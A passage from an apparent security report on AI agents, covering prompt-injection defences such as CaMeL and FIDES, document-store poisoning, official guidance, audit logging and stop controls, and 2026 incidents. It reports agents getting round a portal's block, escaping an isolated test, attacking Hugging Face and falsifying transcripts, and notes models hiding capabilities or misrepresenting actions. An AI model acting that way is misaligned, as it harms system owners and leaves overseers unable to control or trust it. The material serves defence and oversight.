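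CaMeL works well when the planning model can write the steps in advance. If Alice asks it to "do whatever the supplier's email requests", no useful plan exists until something has read the email. CaMeL's plan can't depend on what a tool returns, so it can't handle such a request safely. Alice should perhaps not make that request of any agent connected to the payment system, but office work includes many harmless requests of this kind, such as completing the items on a to-do list.

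### FIDES: reading untrusted text at a price

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, also stores untrusted data under names, but it is more flexible because the planning model can open a stored item when it needs to. Opening an item makes the prompt untrusted, which restricts the agent's later actions. The model can often avoid this by having a second, isolated model extract one detail in a fixed format. For example, a yes-or-no answer about whether an email mentions a delivery date gives an attacker much less influence than the full text.

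With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. When the researchers turned the policy checks off, practical attacks worked against all the designs they tested, including FIDES. Hiding text from the planning model was therefore not enough on its own, and the security came from the policy checks refusing calls.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same kind of policy enforcement. With o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, the gain was 16%. FIDES therefore loses fewer tasks to policy enforcement than a crude version of the rule does, but adding it does not make an unprotected agent more useful. Without policy checks, its extra machinery lowered task completion by 6.3% compared with the basic agent.

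Accounts differ on how much these defences reduce an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes CaMeL's loss of usefulness as comparatively modest, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of other agents. Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's creators, write that such defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% and use more tokens. These accounts can both be true, since "up to" refers to the worst case and the loss depends on the model and the type of task. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL should lose less usefulness as models get better at planning and writing code. This is plausible but needs new measurements, since GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024.

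### Counting the approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are also unfair. Researchers usually count a task as failed if the protected agent would have needed a person's approval, but they let the unprotected agent act freely. In practice, a firm would rarely let an unprotected agent make payments without asking anyone. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure the share of $n$ tasks that an agent completes with at most $k$ human interventions:

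$TCR@k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : \text{task } i \text{ succeeds and } v_i \le k\,\}\bigr|$

Here $v_i$ is the number of tool calls in task $i$ that break the policy and need approval. Suppose the contract assistant handles 100 invoices. It completes 70 without approval and 25 with one approval each, and it fails on the other 5. Then $TCR@0$ is 70% and $TCR@1$ is 95%. If an unprotected assistant also completed 95 invoices, its completion rate would be 25 percentage points higher than the contract assistant's $TCR@0$ but equal to its $TCR@1$.

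Their own agent, Prudentia, adds two things to FIDES. Its planning model has access to the labels and policies, so it can delay opening an untrusted text until necessary. It can also prompt the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action that follows from it. For a harmless email containing ten tasks, the user gives one endorsement instead of ten approvals.

On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without interventions than FIDES did, and cut total interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no interventions on WASP, a second benchmark, but that result is less impressive because the WASP tasks never require the agent to base its plan on what it reads.

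Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue, but an endorsement covers more than an approval does. If Alice endorses the supplier's email because the invoice looks right, she also endorses the instruction to change the account, and the trusted action test no longer protects her. The researchers measured interventions without any attacks and assumed that a person would approve the calls in successful runs, so their results show how often the agent has to ask but not how well people judge its requests. For payments, the firm would do better to have her endorse only the invoice amount.

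The benchmarks also leave out much of the work of deployment. Kolluri and colleagues themselves added the labels and policies to the tasks, whereas a firm would have to label a mailbox with years of forwarded messages, attachments and copied text. The guarantee also assumes that the tools can be trusted, so it does not cover a malicious MCP tool description.

The latest follow-up work extends CaMeL. *CaMeLoT*, from September 2026, adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. Such rules could require a phone confirmation before any payment to a new account, or require that every payment eventually produces a record, which checking single calls can't guarantee. *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, from October, examines systems of several agents. Each agent receives other agents' messages as tool outputs, so CaMeL treats them as untrusted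 and prevents an injection from changing the plans of one agent after another. This also makes it harder for agents to respond to each other's legitimate findings.

### What the guidance recommends

BSI, the German cyber security agency, warned in July 2023 that indirect prompt injection was an "intrinsic vulnerability" of applications with a built-in language model. Its November 2025 guide, *Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, covers countermeasures against evasion attacks, which manipulate a model through its input while it is in use and so include indirect prompt injection. The guide is for developers and IT managers who run a pre-trained model, and includes a checklist and worked use cases, according to Paganini (2025), in *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*.

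BSI suggests three measures as a baseline, as listed by Hussain, in *BSI*, a software vendor's blog post.

- Model action privilege minimisation applies least privilege to the actions a model can trigger.
- Labels and reasoning mark data and actions, so that people can trace the basis for a decision.
- Structured prompts separate the developer's instructions from users' data, for instance with tags.

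The labels come closest to information flow control. Hussain says they mark what the model has generated, perhaps with a watermark, and keep the basis for its decisions traceable. Such a label would help Alice or an investigator see that a new account number came from an email. It wouldn't stop the change unless the firm also configured its software to refuse calls based on untrusted data, and Hussain's description of the baseline includes no such rule. Structured prompts are weaker still, because they work only if the model follows the separation.

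Beyond the baseline, the guide includes the Dual LLM pattern and a related design in which the agent commits to a plan before executing it, and it recommends that users explicitly confirm actions. A firm that adopted all of these would have a system close to CaMeL. But the guide is advisory, and a firm could complete the three baseline measures and still have an assistant that follows instructions in a supplier's email if its job includes updating bank details.

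BSI compiled the measures from public sources and checked that existing tools or software libraries offer them, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026). This makes the guide practical but favours established measures over newer ones. BSI does not claim that its list is complete, and expects attacks to change as quickly as the models do.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025) is a taxonomy that gives developers and security staff common names for attacks. According to the OECD, it covers direct and indirect prompt injection and the security of agents, and pairs each category of attack with mitigations and their limitations. It treats the poisoning of a retrieval system's documents as a form of indirect injection. Since no mitigation gives full protection, it suggests that designers assume some injections will succeed, and mentions using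 several models with different permissions. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance. It helps a firm put EchoLeak and the supplier's email in the same category, but doesn't specify which flows to forbid.

### Poisoned document stores

An attacker who can add text to a document store can insert a false statement and wait for someone to ask about it, without giving the model any instructions. In 2024, Wei Zou and colleagues presented PoisonedRAG, an attack that inserts passages designed to be retrieved for a particular question and to support a false answer. With five such passages per question in a store of millions, the systems they tested gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time.

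A large store offers little protection because the model receives only the few passages that match best. If the search returns five passages and the attacker wrote most of them, the thousands of legitimate passages it didn't return have no effect on the answer.

Later attacks needed fewer passages. In 2024, Zhaorun Chen and colleagues attacked the memories and knowledge bases of three kinds of agent. They succeeded more than 80% of the time on average after poisoning less than 0.1% of the entries, which would be fewer than ten passages in the contract assistant's store. In 2025, Baolei Zhang and colleagues described an attack that uses one passage per question. Avital Shafran and colleagues showed that a single document can also make a system refuse to answer a chosen question. An attacker could use this to hide a contract clause instead of falsifying it.

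In a second 2025 paper, Zhang's team compared 13 attacks and 7 defences. The attacks did well on the standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions of them, so success rates from the standard sets may overstate the danger for some real stores. The defences did not provide robust protection, so a firm can't rely on detecting poisoned passages after they have entered the store.

Labels can limit the damage if the firm assigns them when a document arrives. Suppose a supplier sends a price list with a false price, and the document store labels it untrusted. The assistant can quote the price to Alice with a warning about its source, but it can't release a payment based on it. This protection fails if an employee saves the same list in the contracts folder and the store labels documents by who saved them. The label should depend on who wrote the document, even when a trusted colleague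 adds the file.

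## Monitoring agents' actions: the six-agency and Singapore guidance

A firm that labels its documents will still sometimes label one wrongly, or have an employee endorse a forged account number. It then depends on records of what the agent did, alerts that someone acts on, and a way to stop the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* covers all three. The guidance is from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies: the US cyber security agency CISA, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026.

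### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and give an invented scenario for each.

| Risk group | Scenario | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts | An attacker takes over a minor tool and gains the agent's privileges |
| Design and configuration | A support agent looks up customers' accounts and uses an outside scheduling component | The agent keeps relying on permission decisions from start-up after an attacker has taken over the component |
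| Behaviour | An agent installs security patches on company devices | A malicious insider asks it to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and it does |
| Structural | Planning, retrieval and execution agents pass unclear tasks to one another | The system overloads, agents accept false outputs, and one selects a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Several agents together approve payments or update records | The result is wrong, and fragmented logs don't reveal which agent caused the error |

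The organisation in the procurement scenario gave its agent broad access to reduce friction, and evaluated the permissions only when it deployed the agent. Other agents came to trust the procurement agent's outputs. The audit logs looked legitimate, but they would have been more useful if they had also recorded which tool's output the model read before each approval.

The fault in the support scenario is the timing of the access decision. The agencies recommend that a central policy decision point make a new decision for each request. This catches withdrawn permissions and gives the firm a log entry for every request, whereas a decision cached at start-up may produce only one entry.

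The patching agent is a particular problem for investigators because it deletes evidence. The insider was not in the privileged IT group, but the agent had write access to the whole file system and did not check who was asking. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, and running agents where they can't write to logs.

Accountability is hard even without an attacker. An agent can start further agents that its operators don't see, and the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. Tools may act outside the part of the system that operators monitor. Recording everything doesn't fully solve this, because the logs are long, repetitive and loosely structured.

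### Low-risk tasks and immature standards

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but they also observe that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. Much of their guide covers actions that this advice would exclude, such as high-stakes decisions that need human approval. This makes sense if they expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend.

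The firm could follow this advice more closely by having the contract assistant only check invoices and leaving payments to a clerk. But even checking involves confidential prices, so a strict reader might rule that out too. The agencies also suggest considering whether an agent is right for a repetitive task. If the firm's suppliers send invoices in a fixed format, ordinary software could compare them with purchase orders, and no email could change its instructions.

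Besides immature standards, the agencies acknowledge that security tools have gaps, that governance designed for people doesn't always suit agents, and that existing threat lists may miss attacks unique to agents. They also warn that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". A firm therefore has reason to monitor its assistant even after testing it thoroughly.

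### Advice for operators

The six agencies recommend monitoring an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. This includes user prompts, tool calls, memory reads and writes, decisions, and changes to the agent's identity or privileges. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems, so that an operator can compare the agent's own reports with other systems' logs. If the assistant reports that it checked an invoice but the contract store has no record of a search, the operator can tell that something is wrong.

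The agencies also suggest using redundant agents that check one another's outputs. This can catch random mistakes but is weaker against injection, since two agents that read the same forged email may both accept it, especially if they use the same model. For high-stakes actions, they therefore recommend human approval in addition to agreement among agents.

Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A wrong delivery date in the supplier records is easy to correct, so the assistant might change the date without approval, but a payment to a new account is hard to recover and should wait for a person's approval.

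*Securing Agentic AI* (2026), dated 17 June, is guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), which is unrelated to the Cloud Security Alliance. It is an addendum to two documents from 2024. The first sets out security principles for the whole life of an AI system, and the second is a companion guide to measures that system owners "may consider". CSA presents the addendum as a release for public consultation, and neither it nor the six-agency guide is binding.

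The addendum's controls cover authorisation, limits on agency (an agent's freedom to choose and carry out actions), monitoring and logging, and human approval. A firm could authorise the contract assistant to pay invoices, limit its agency to one payment per invoice, to the account on file, and require an employee to approve any exception. The log would show how often exceptions occurred and who approved them. If Alice approved 200 exceptions in a month and refused none, the firm should check whether she was reading them.

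CSA writes for system owners, who may have bought the model, the tools and the agent software from three different companies. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide their advice among developers, vendors and operators. Under that division, a firm that only operates the assistant can't carry out some of the most useful recommendations itself, such as logging by default, so it has to demand them when it buys the product.

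### A record of one action

A useful record of an action that a model initiated identifies the user, the agent, the model version, the inputs and their provenance, the tool and its arguments, the policy decision and the result. For the change of bank details in the fraud, it might look like this:

```
{
  "time": "14:03:27",
  "task": "invoice 4471",
  "user": "Alice",
  "agent": "contract assistant, version 3.2, copy 118",
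  "model": {
    "requested": "model-x",
    "responded": "model-x, October release"
  },
  "inputs": [
    {"id": "request 1", "author": "Alice", "hash": "5b1e..."},
    {"id": "contract 208, passage 14", "author": "firm and supplier", "hash": "e270..."},
    {"id": "email 9313", "author": "outside sender", "hash": "c07a..."}
  ],
  "tool": "change_bank_details",
  "arguments": {"supplier": "1182", "account": "ends in 7725"},
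  "account_found_in": "email 9313",
  "policy": {
    "decision": "allow",
    "rule": "supplier records, version 7",
    "approved_by": "nobody"
  },
  "result": {"status": "changed", "old_account": "ends in 4410"},
  "previous_entry": "9e44..."
}
```

An investigator could see from this entry that Alice started the task, that the new account number appeared in an outside email, and that the policy allowed the change without anyone's approval. The investigator could then search for other tasks that used the same email or paid the same account. The firm can use the old account number to restore the supplier's record.

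The software around the model should record the user, the inputs and the tool call, the policy engine should record which rule it applied, and the payment system should record whether the change went through. The model should not write any of these fields. If each system keeps its own log, the shared task number connects their entries.

The field `account_found_in` is easier to produce than full provenance. Software can search the inputs for the account number because the model has to copy it exactly. This method fails for information that the model can rephrase or calculate, such as a price per box. For that information, the firm would need the labels that FIDES and CaMeL use.

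NIST's AU controls leave most of these choices to the organisation, so a firm could follow them and still omit the email from its records.

### Making changes to the log visible

The last field in the record helps to reveal tampering. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing the text changes the code. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, the entries form a chain:

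$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$

Here $r_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\parallel$ joins the two texts. If an intruder edits the entry for 14:03 to remove the email, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the value in the next entry.

An intruder who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash, or cut off the end of the chain. The firm can detect this if it regularly sends the latest hash to a separate system, say every minute. To go unnoticed, the intruder would then have to break into that system too, or change only entries logged since the last hash was sent. The firm also needs a second copy of the log, because the chain can't restore altered or deleted entries. Nor can the chain show that an entry was already false when a compromised program wrote it.

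The six agencies recommend mutual transport layer security for calls between agents and services "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender cannot credibly deny having sent a command. In this protocol, the two programs prove their identities to each other with certificates before exchanging data. But the connection is poor evidence for an outsider because both programs then protect the data with shared keys, so the payment system could have fabricated a message that appears to come from the assistant. The agencies also recommend signing authorised commands, which gives better evidence because only the assistant's private key could produce the signature.

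### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Programs from different companies often log the same information under different names, which makes their logs hard to combine. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, defines common names. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, and a trace links the spans that belong to one request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating and running agents, and its list of operations includes retrieval and tool execution.

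The conventions cover part of the record above.

| Part of the record | Field in OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|
| User | None specific to agents |
| Agent | Name, identifier and version, where available |
| Model | The model requested and the model that responded |
| Inputs | Chat history and system instructions, both opt-in |
| Provenance | An identifier for the data source; no trust label for each passage |
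| Tool and arguments | Tool name and details of the call |
| Policy decision | None |
| Result | Type of error, if the operation failed |

Recording both model names is useful because a provider may use a specific release to answer a request that gives only a general model name. According to the conventions, the provider's name is only the software's best guess, since one company's interface may pass requests to another company's model.

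"Opt-in" means that the software leaves the field out unless someone turns it on, so by default the assistant's trace would omit the text of the supplier's email. That default is sensible for privacy, but a firm that keeps it will not have the text in the trace when it investigates an incident. The firm would also have to add its own fields for Alice's identity and the policy decision.

The conventions were designed to help engineers find slow or failing requests, and engineers doing this often keep only a sample of traces to save money. If the firm keeps 10% of its traces, it has a 90% chance of losing the trace of a particular fraud. It should keep every trace that includes a change or a payment, even if it samples the rest.

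The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that those for generative AI and MCP still had "Development" status in May 2026, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* shows the same status. Every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed them. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 conventions for MCP, and 1.40 a span for retrieval. Greptime also reports that the project dropped an earlier format with a separate event for each message because long conversations produced so many events that engineers struggled to search and connect them.

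Such changes can cause an investigator to miss evidence. Version 1.37 renamed the field `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, but OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep its old format by default. A firm may therefore have one agent using the old name and another using the new one. A search for either name would miss the other agent's records without producing an error.

### One harmful action in 10,000

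Suppose a firm's agents carry out 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. A detector catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It produces about 100 false alarms a day:

$0.01 \times 9{,}999 \approx 100$

The probability that an alert is real is therefore

$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alert}) = \dfrac{0.99 \times 1}{0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$

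or about 1%. The detector is accurate, but harmful actions are so rare that the false alarms greatly outnumber them.

If the firm permanently blocked every flagged action, it would reject about 100 legitimate actions for each harmful one. Holding flagged actions for review is more reasonable. At five minutes per alert, the reviews would take about eight and a half hours a day. This is a full-time job in which 99 of every 100 cases are harmless, so the reviewer would be prone to approval fatigue. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of the real cases, the combined detection rate falls from 99% to 79%.

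If the firm reviewed only 20 of the 100 alerts to save time, it would see the harmful action on only one day in five. If it instead reviewed 100 random actions, it would have a 1% chance of including the harmful one.

Random samples are also a poor way to measure what the detector misses. The detector misses one harmful action every 100 days on average, so a reviewer who checked 1% of the unflagged actions would find a missed case about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years. Instead, the firm has to plant harmless imitations of attacks and count how many the detector catches. A detector that misses 1% of attacks still has a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row, so the firm needs several hundred tests to support a claim of 99% detection. Even then, real attackers may use methods that the tests don't include.

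Reducing false alarms helps more than improving detection. If the false alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, the firm would get about two alerts a day, one of them real. A second detector could achieve this if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Two detectors that look for suspicious wording in the same email will often make the same mistakes.

The firm doesn't need a detector for some actions. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 daily actions change a supplier's bank details. Finance staff could hold all 50 and phone each supplier. At ten minutes a call, this would take about as long as reviewing the 100 alerts, and it would catch the forged change even if nothing about it looked unusual. This works because the firm knows in advance which actions could cost it a lot of money. Detectors are more useful for the remaining 9,950 actions, where the harm is smaller or harder to predict.

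An alert about a payment also has to arrive before the money leaves, which may happen within seconds of the tool call. The six agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. With a false alarm rate of 1%, such a rule should restrict as little as possible. For example, it could hold one payment while the assistant continues to answer questions about contracts.

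### What a log cannot show

Many agents produce an explanation before they act, but a log of that explanation may leave out what influenced the action. A model generates its explanation in the same way as its other output. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models chose "(A)" more often, even when it was wrong, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

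Models trained to reason at length have the same problem. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions that included hints to the answer and looked at cases in which the models had used the hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may differ, but a firm can't assume that a plausible explanation is complete.

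The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend alerts for when an agent's actions differ from what it said it would do. These are useful when the two plainly conflict, for example if the assistant writes that it is looking up a delivery date and then changes an account number. In the bank-details fraud, however, the assistant could truthfully write that it was updating the account as the supplier's email requested. Its explanation would match its action, so the payment would go to the attacker without triggering this alert.

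The log shows that the email was in the prompt, but not that it caused the tool call. An investigator can test this by running the same prompt with and without the email, using simulated tools that change nothing. Each version has to be run many times because the model's output varies. If the model requests the change in 18 of 20 runs with the email and in none without it, the email is very probably the cause. The test requires the full prompt and the same release of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn by then.

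Tools create another gap in monitoring, because a log can record what the assistant sent to an outside accounting service and what came back, but not what else the service did with the data. The agencies warn that a compromised agent could use its tools to send data out unnoticed.

Monitoring may also fail because the agent behaves differently when observed. The agencies warn that models can change their behaviour during evaluations, and that some systems have hidden their capabilities or misrepresented their actions to avoid constraints. They recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including its monitors. Records from systems the agent can't influence, such as the bank's own list of transfers, also help.

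### The cost of recording everything

An investigator could answer many questions with a complete record of every prompt, and storage is not the main obstacle to keeping one. If each of the 10,000 daily actions had a prompt of 20,000 tokens, or roughly 80 kilobytes, the log would grow by 800 megabytes a day, and a year's worth would fit on an ordinary laptop.

The log is a problem because it would hold in one place contract passages, suppliers' emails, bank details and every question an employee had asked. An engineer who can read the log to fix a fault could then read contracts that the retrieval filter would have blocked for her. Managers could also use the log to watch how individual employees work. Alice may avoid asking the assistant a question if she thinks her manager will see it.

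The firm can split the record in two. The main log would contain identifiers, hashes, the tool, the policy decision and the result, and the security team could search it freely. The full texts would go into an encrypted store that two people must open together. If many prompts contain the same contract passage, the store needs only one copy.

Keeping the texts separately also lets the firm delete them without breaking the hash chain, because the chain contains only their hashes. But someone could recover a short text, such as an account number, from its hash by trying every possible number. The firm can prevent this by adding a random value to each text before hashing it, keeping that value in the encrypted store, and deleting it with the text.

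The right retention period depends on how long it takes to discover the harm. In the bank-details fraud, the firm may learn of the theft only when the real supplier complains that it hasn't been paid, perhaps two months later. If the firm deletes full texts after 30 days, the email will be gone from the store by then. Legal duties to keep logs may also set a minimum for some organisations.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

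The six agencies recommend that people be able to interrupt a running task, and that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. They also want organisations to prepare and test procedures for containing a compromised agent. The guide leaves each organisation to decide who may order a stop.

For the contract assistant, several people need this power, each over a different part of the system. Alice should be able to cancel her own task. A finance manager should be able to hold all payments the assistant has requested, without first convincing the security team that something is wrong. The security team should be able to disable one copy of the assistant, or all of them, at any hour. The owner of the payment system should be able to block the bank-details tool for every agent. The firm could let any one of these people stop the assistant but require two to restart it, since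 a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart.

The control has to work outside the model. Typing "stop" into the conversation only adds more text to the prompt, and the model may not follow it. In an emergency, the firm could proceed in this order:

1. Hold all of the assistant's pending payments in the payment system.
2. Block its identity at every enforcement point and revoke its tokens. A service that checks tokens without contacting the login service may otherwise accept one until it expires, perhaps half an hour later.
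3. Stop the running copies and any agents they have started.
4. Save the logs, the prompts and the long-term memory before anyone repairs or restarts anything.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause errors. If the agent has paid an invoice but hasn't yet marked it as paid, another copy may pay it again after a restart. The payment system can prevent this by refusing a second payment with the same invoice number.

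The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one that behaved well. Returning to an earlier version restores the agent's software and settings but doesn't undo the agent's actions. The firm also has to restore the supplier's old account number from the log and check every payment since the change. If the assistant stored the forged number in its long-term memory, the firm has to delete it from there too, or the restored version may use it for the next invoice.

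Payments are the hardest to undo. An instant euro transfer reaches the recipient within ten seconds, and the sender's bank can then only ask for the money back, which the recipient may already have moved. The agencies advise organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency, and for payments this means adding a delay before the money leaves. If the firm held every first payment to a new account for a day, the finance manager would have time to stop it, but suppliers with genuine new accounts would be paid a day later.

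## Agent intrusions of 2026: what was detected, and when

The six-agency guide's advice on records, alerts and stop controls is for organisations that build, sell or run agents. It is less useful to an organisation that encounters someone else's agent. In 2026, agents from OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics and to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Neither the portal's operator nor Hugging Face knew whose agents they were until OpenAI got in touch.

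### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. One agent requested information from a Medicare statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the public health insurance programme. When the website blocked the request, the agent got around the restriction and opened files that were not public.

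OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept any access.

On 23 November, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Most of the dates below come from a timeline based on those documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The date of public disclosure comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

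| Stage | Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent opened public and non-public files |
| First detection | By 12 August | OpenAI's security team found the event in a review of past runs |
| Attribution to an agent | By 12 August | The same review, which covered OpenAI's own agents |
| Notice to the affected party | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, whose staff saw the message on 11 September |
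| Containment | By 14 September | Services Australia was repairing the portal; it is unclear when the agent's run had ended |
| Public disclosure | 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach |

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach by Australian dates, or 84 days counting from the US date of 18 June. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the event, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and then at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia. During all that time, any other intruder who found the same flaw could have used it.

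The agency was also slow, though its delays were much shorter. OpenAI had emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

Services Australia's systems did not detect the breach, and Albanese said in September that the investigation would examine why. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review but withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public therefore still has no explanation for why the breach went undetected. Accounts of its extent differ. Albanese's media release said an agent had "infiltrated government websites", but BOL News reports that officials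 described its contact with three other sites as authorised access to public information.

### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the harmful activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, also took part.

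Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on the agents' messages and transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face.

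The table combines the detailed chronology that OpenAI published on 26 August with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Stage | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 11–13 July: agents broke into its production systems | 8 July: agents under test reached the internet |
| First detection | Week of 13 July, by its own monitoring | 19 July, by a security monitoring tool |
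| Attribution to an agent | By 16 July, to an agent of unknown origin | 20 July, to its own agents |
| Containment | By 16 July | From 19 July, when staff began stopping the tests |
| Notice to the affected party | Already aware of the intrusion | 20 July |
| Public disclosure | 16 July | 21 July |

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion. The company concluded that an autonomous agent was responsible and reported the attack to the police, but it did not know which model the agent used. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

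Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. That activity had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies made the connection by comparing their findings. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's infrastructure that day, the connection might have taken much longer to make.

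OpenAI had also had several earlier warnings.

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
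- On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator access to a shared service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and made repairs. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the warning signs as ones that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The 27 June case was a failure to act, because the detection worked and people looked into the alert, knew which test was responsible, and let it continue. OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the message board mattered, although staff had found a message board more than a week earlier.

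OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. Both measures would have helped on 27 June, provided the system rated the alert as severe.

OpenAI is also expanding its use of software that monitors models' written reasoning together with their actions. It claims the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made this assessment itself, after the fact. The alert would have prevented the intrusion only if someone had then stopped the test.

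### Which safeguards failed

Permissions, a network boundary, a visible identity and a review of logs could each have prevented or shortened these intrusions. The table shows how this applies to each of the two incidents.

| Safeguard | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Failed at the portal, where an agent without an account opened non-public files; OpenAI's limits on the agent are unclear | Failed at both companies; the agents gained administrator rights at OpenAI and used other people's credentials at Hugging Face |
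| Network boundary | Unclear; the agent could reach public websites, but the limits on its connection are unknown | Failed at OpenAI, where supposedly isolated agents reached the internet and one another |
| Identity visible to the outside system | Unclear whether the agent's requests named OpenAI | Failed; Hugging Face recognised an agent but not its operator |
| Review of logs | Late at OpenAI; Services Australia detected nothing, for reasons the government has not published | Worked at Hugging Face; OpenAI investigated two alerts but did not prevent the attack |

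The logs were not entirely reliable. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, so a transcript could show a different command from the one the agent ran. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but it supports the six agencies' advice to compare an agent's reports with other systems' logs.

Their investigation focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, and some activity was missing from the data. There was so much text that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI, which hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

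Nobody can use these two incidents to estimate how often an ordinary company's agent will break into someone else's system. Both involved agents from one developer of highly capable models, and the agents lacked some of the safeguards in customers' versions. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and agent software could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the rate under its simpler research instructions. If further experiments confirm this, a rate from these tests would greatly overstate the danger from the same model in a product.

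The number of incidents is also uncertain, since organisations can count only the ones they discover. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

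### Recognising another company's agent

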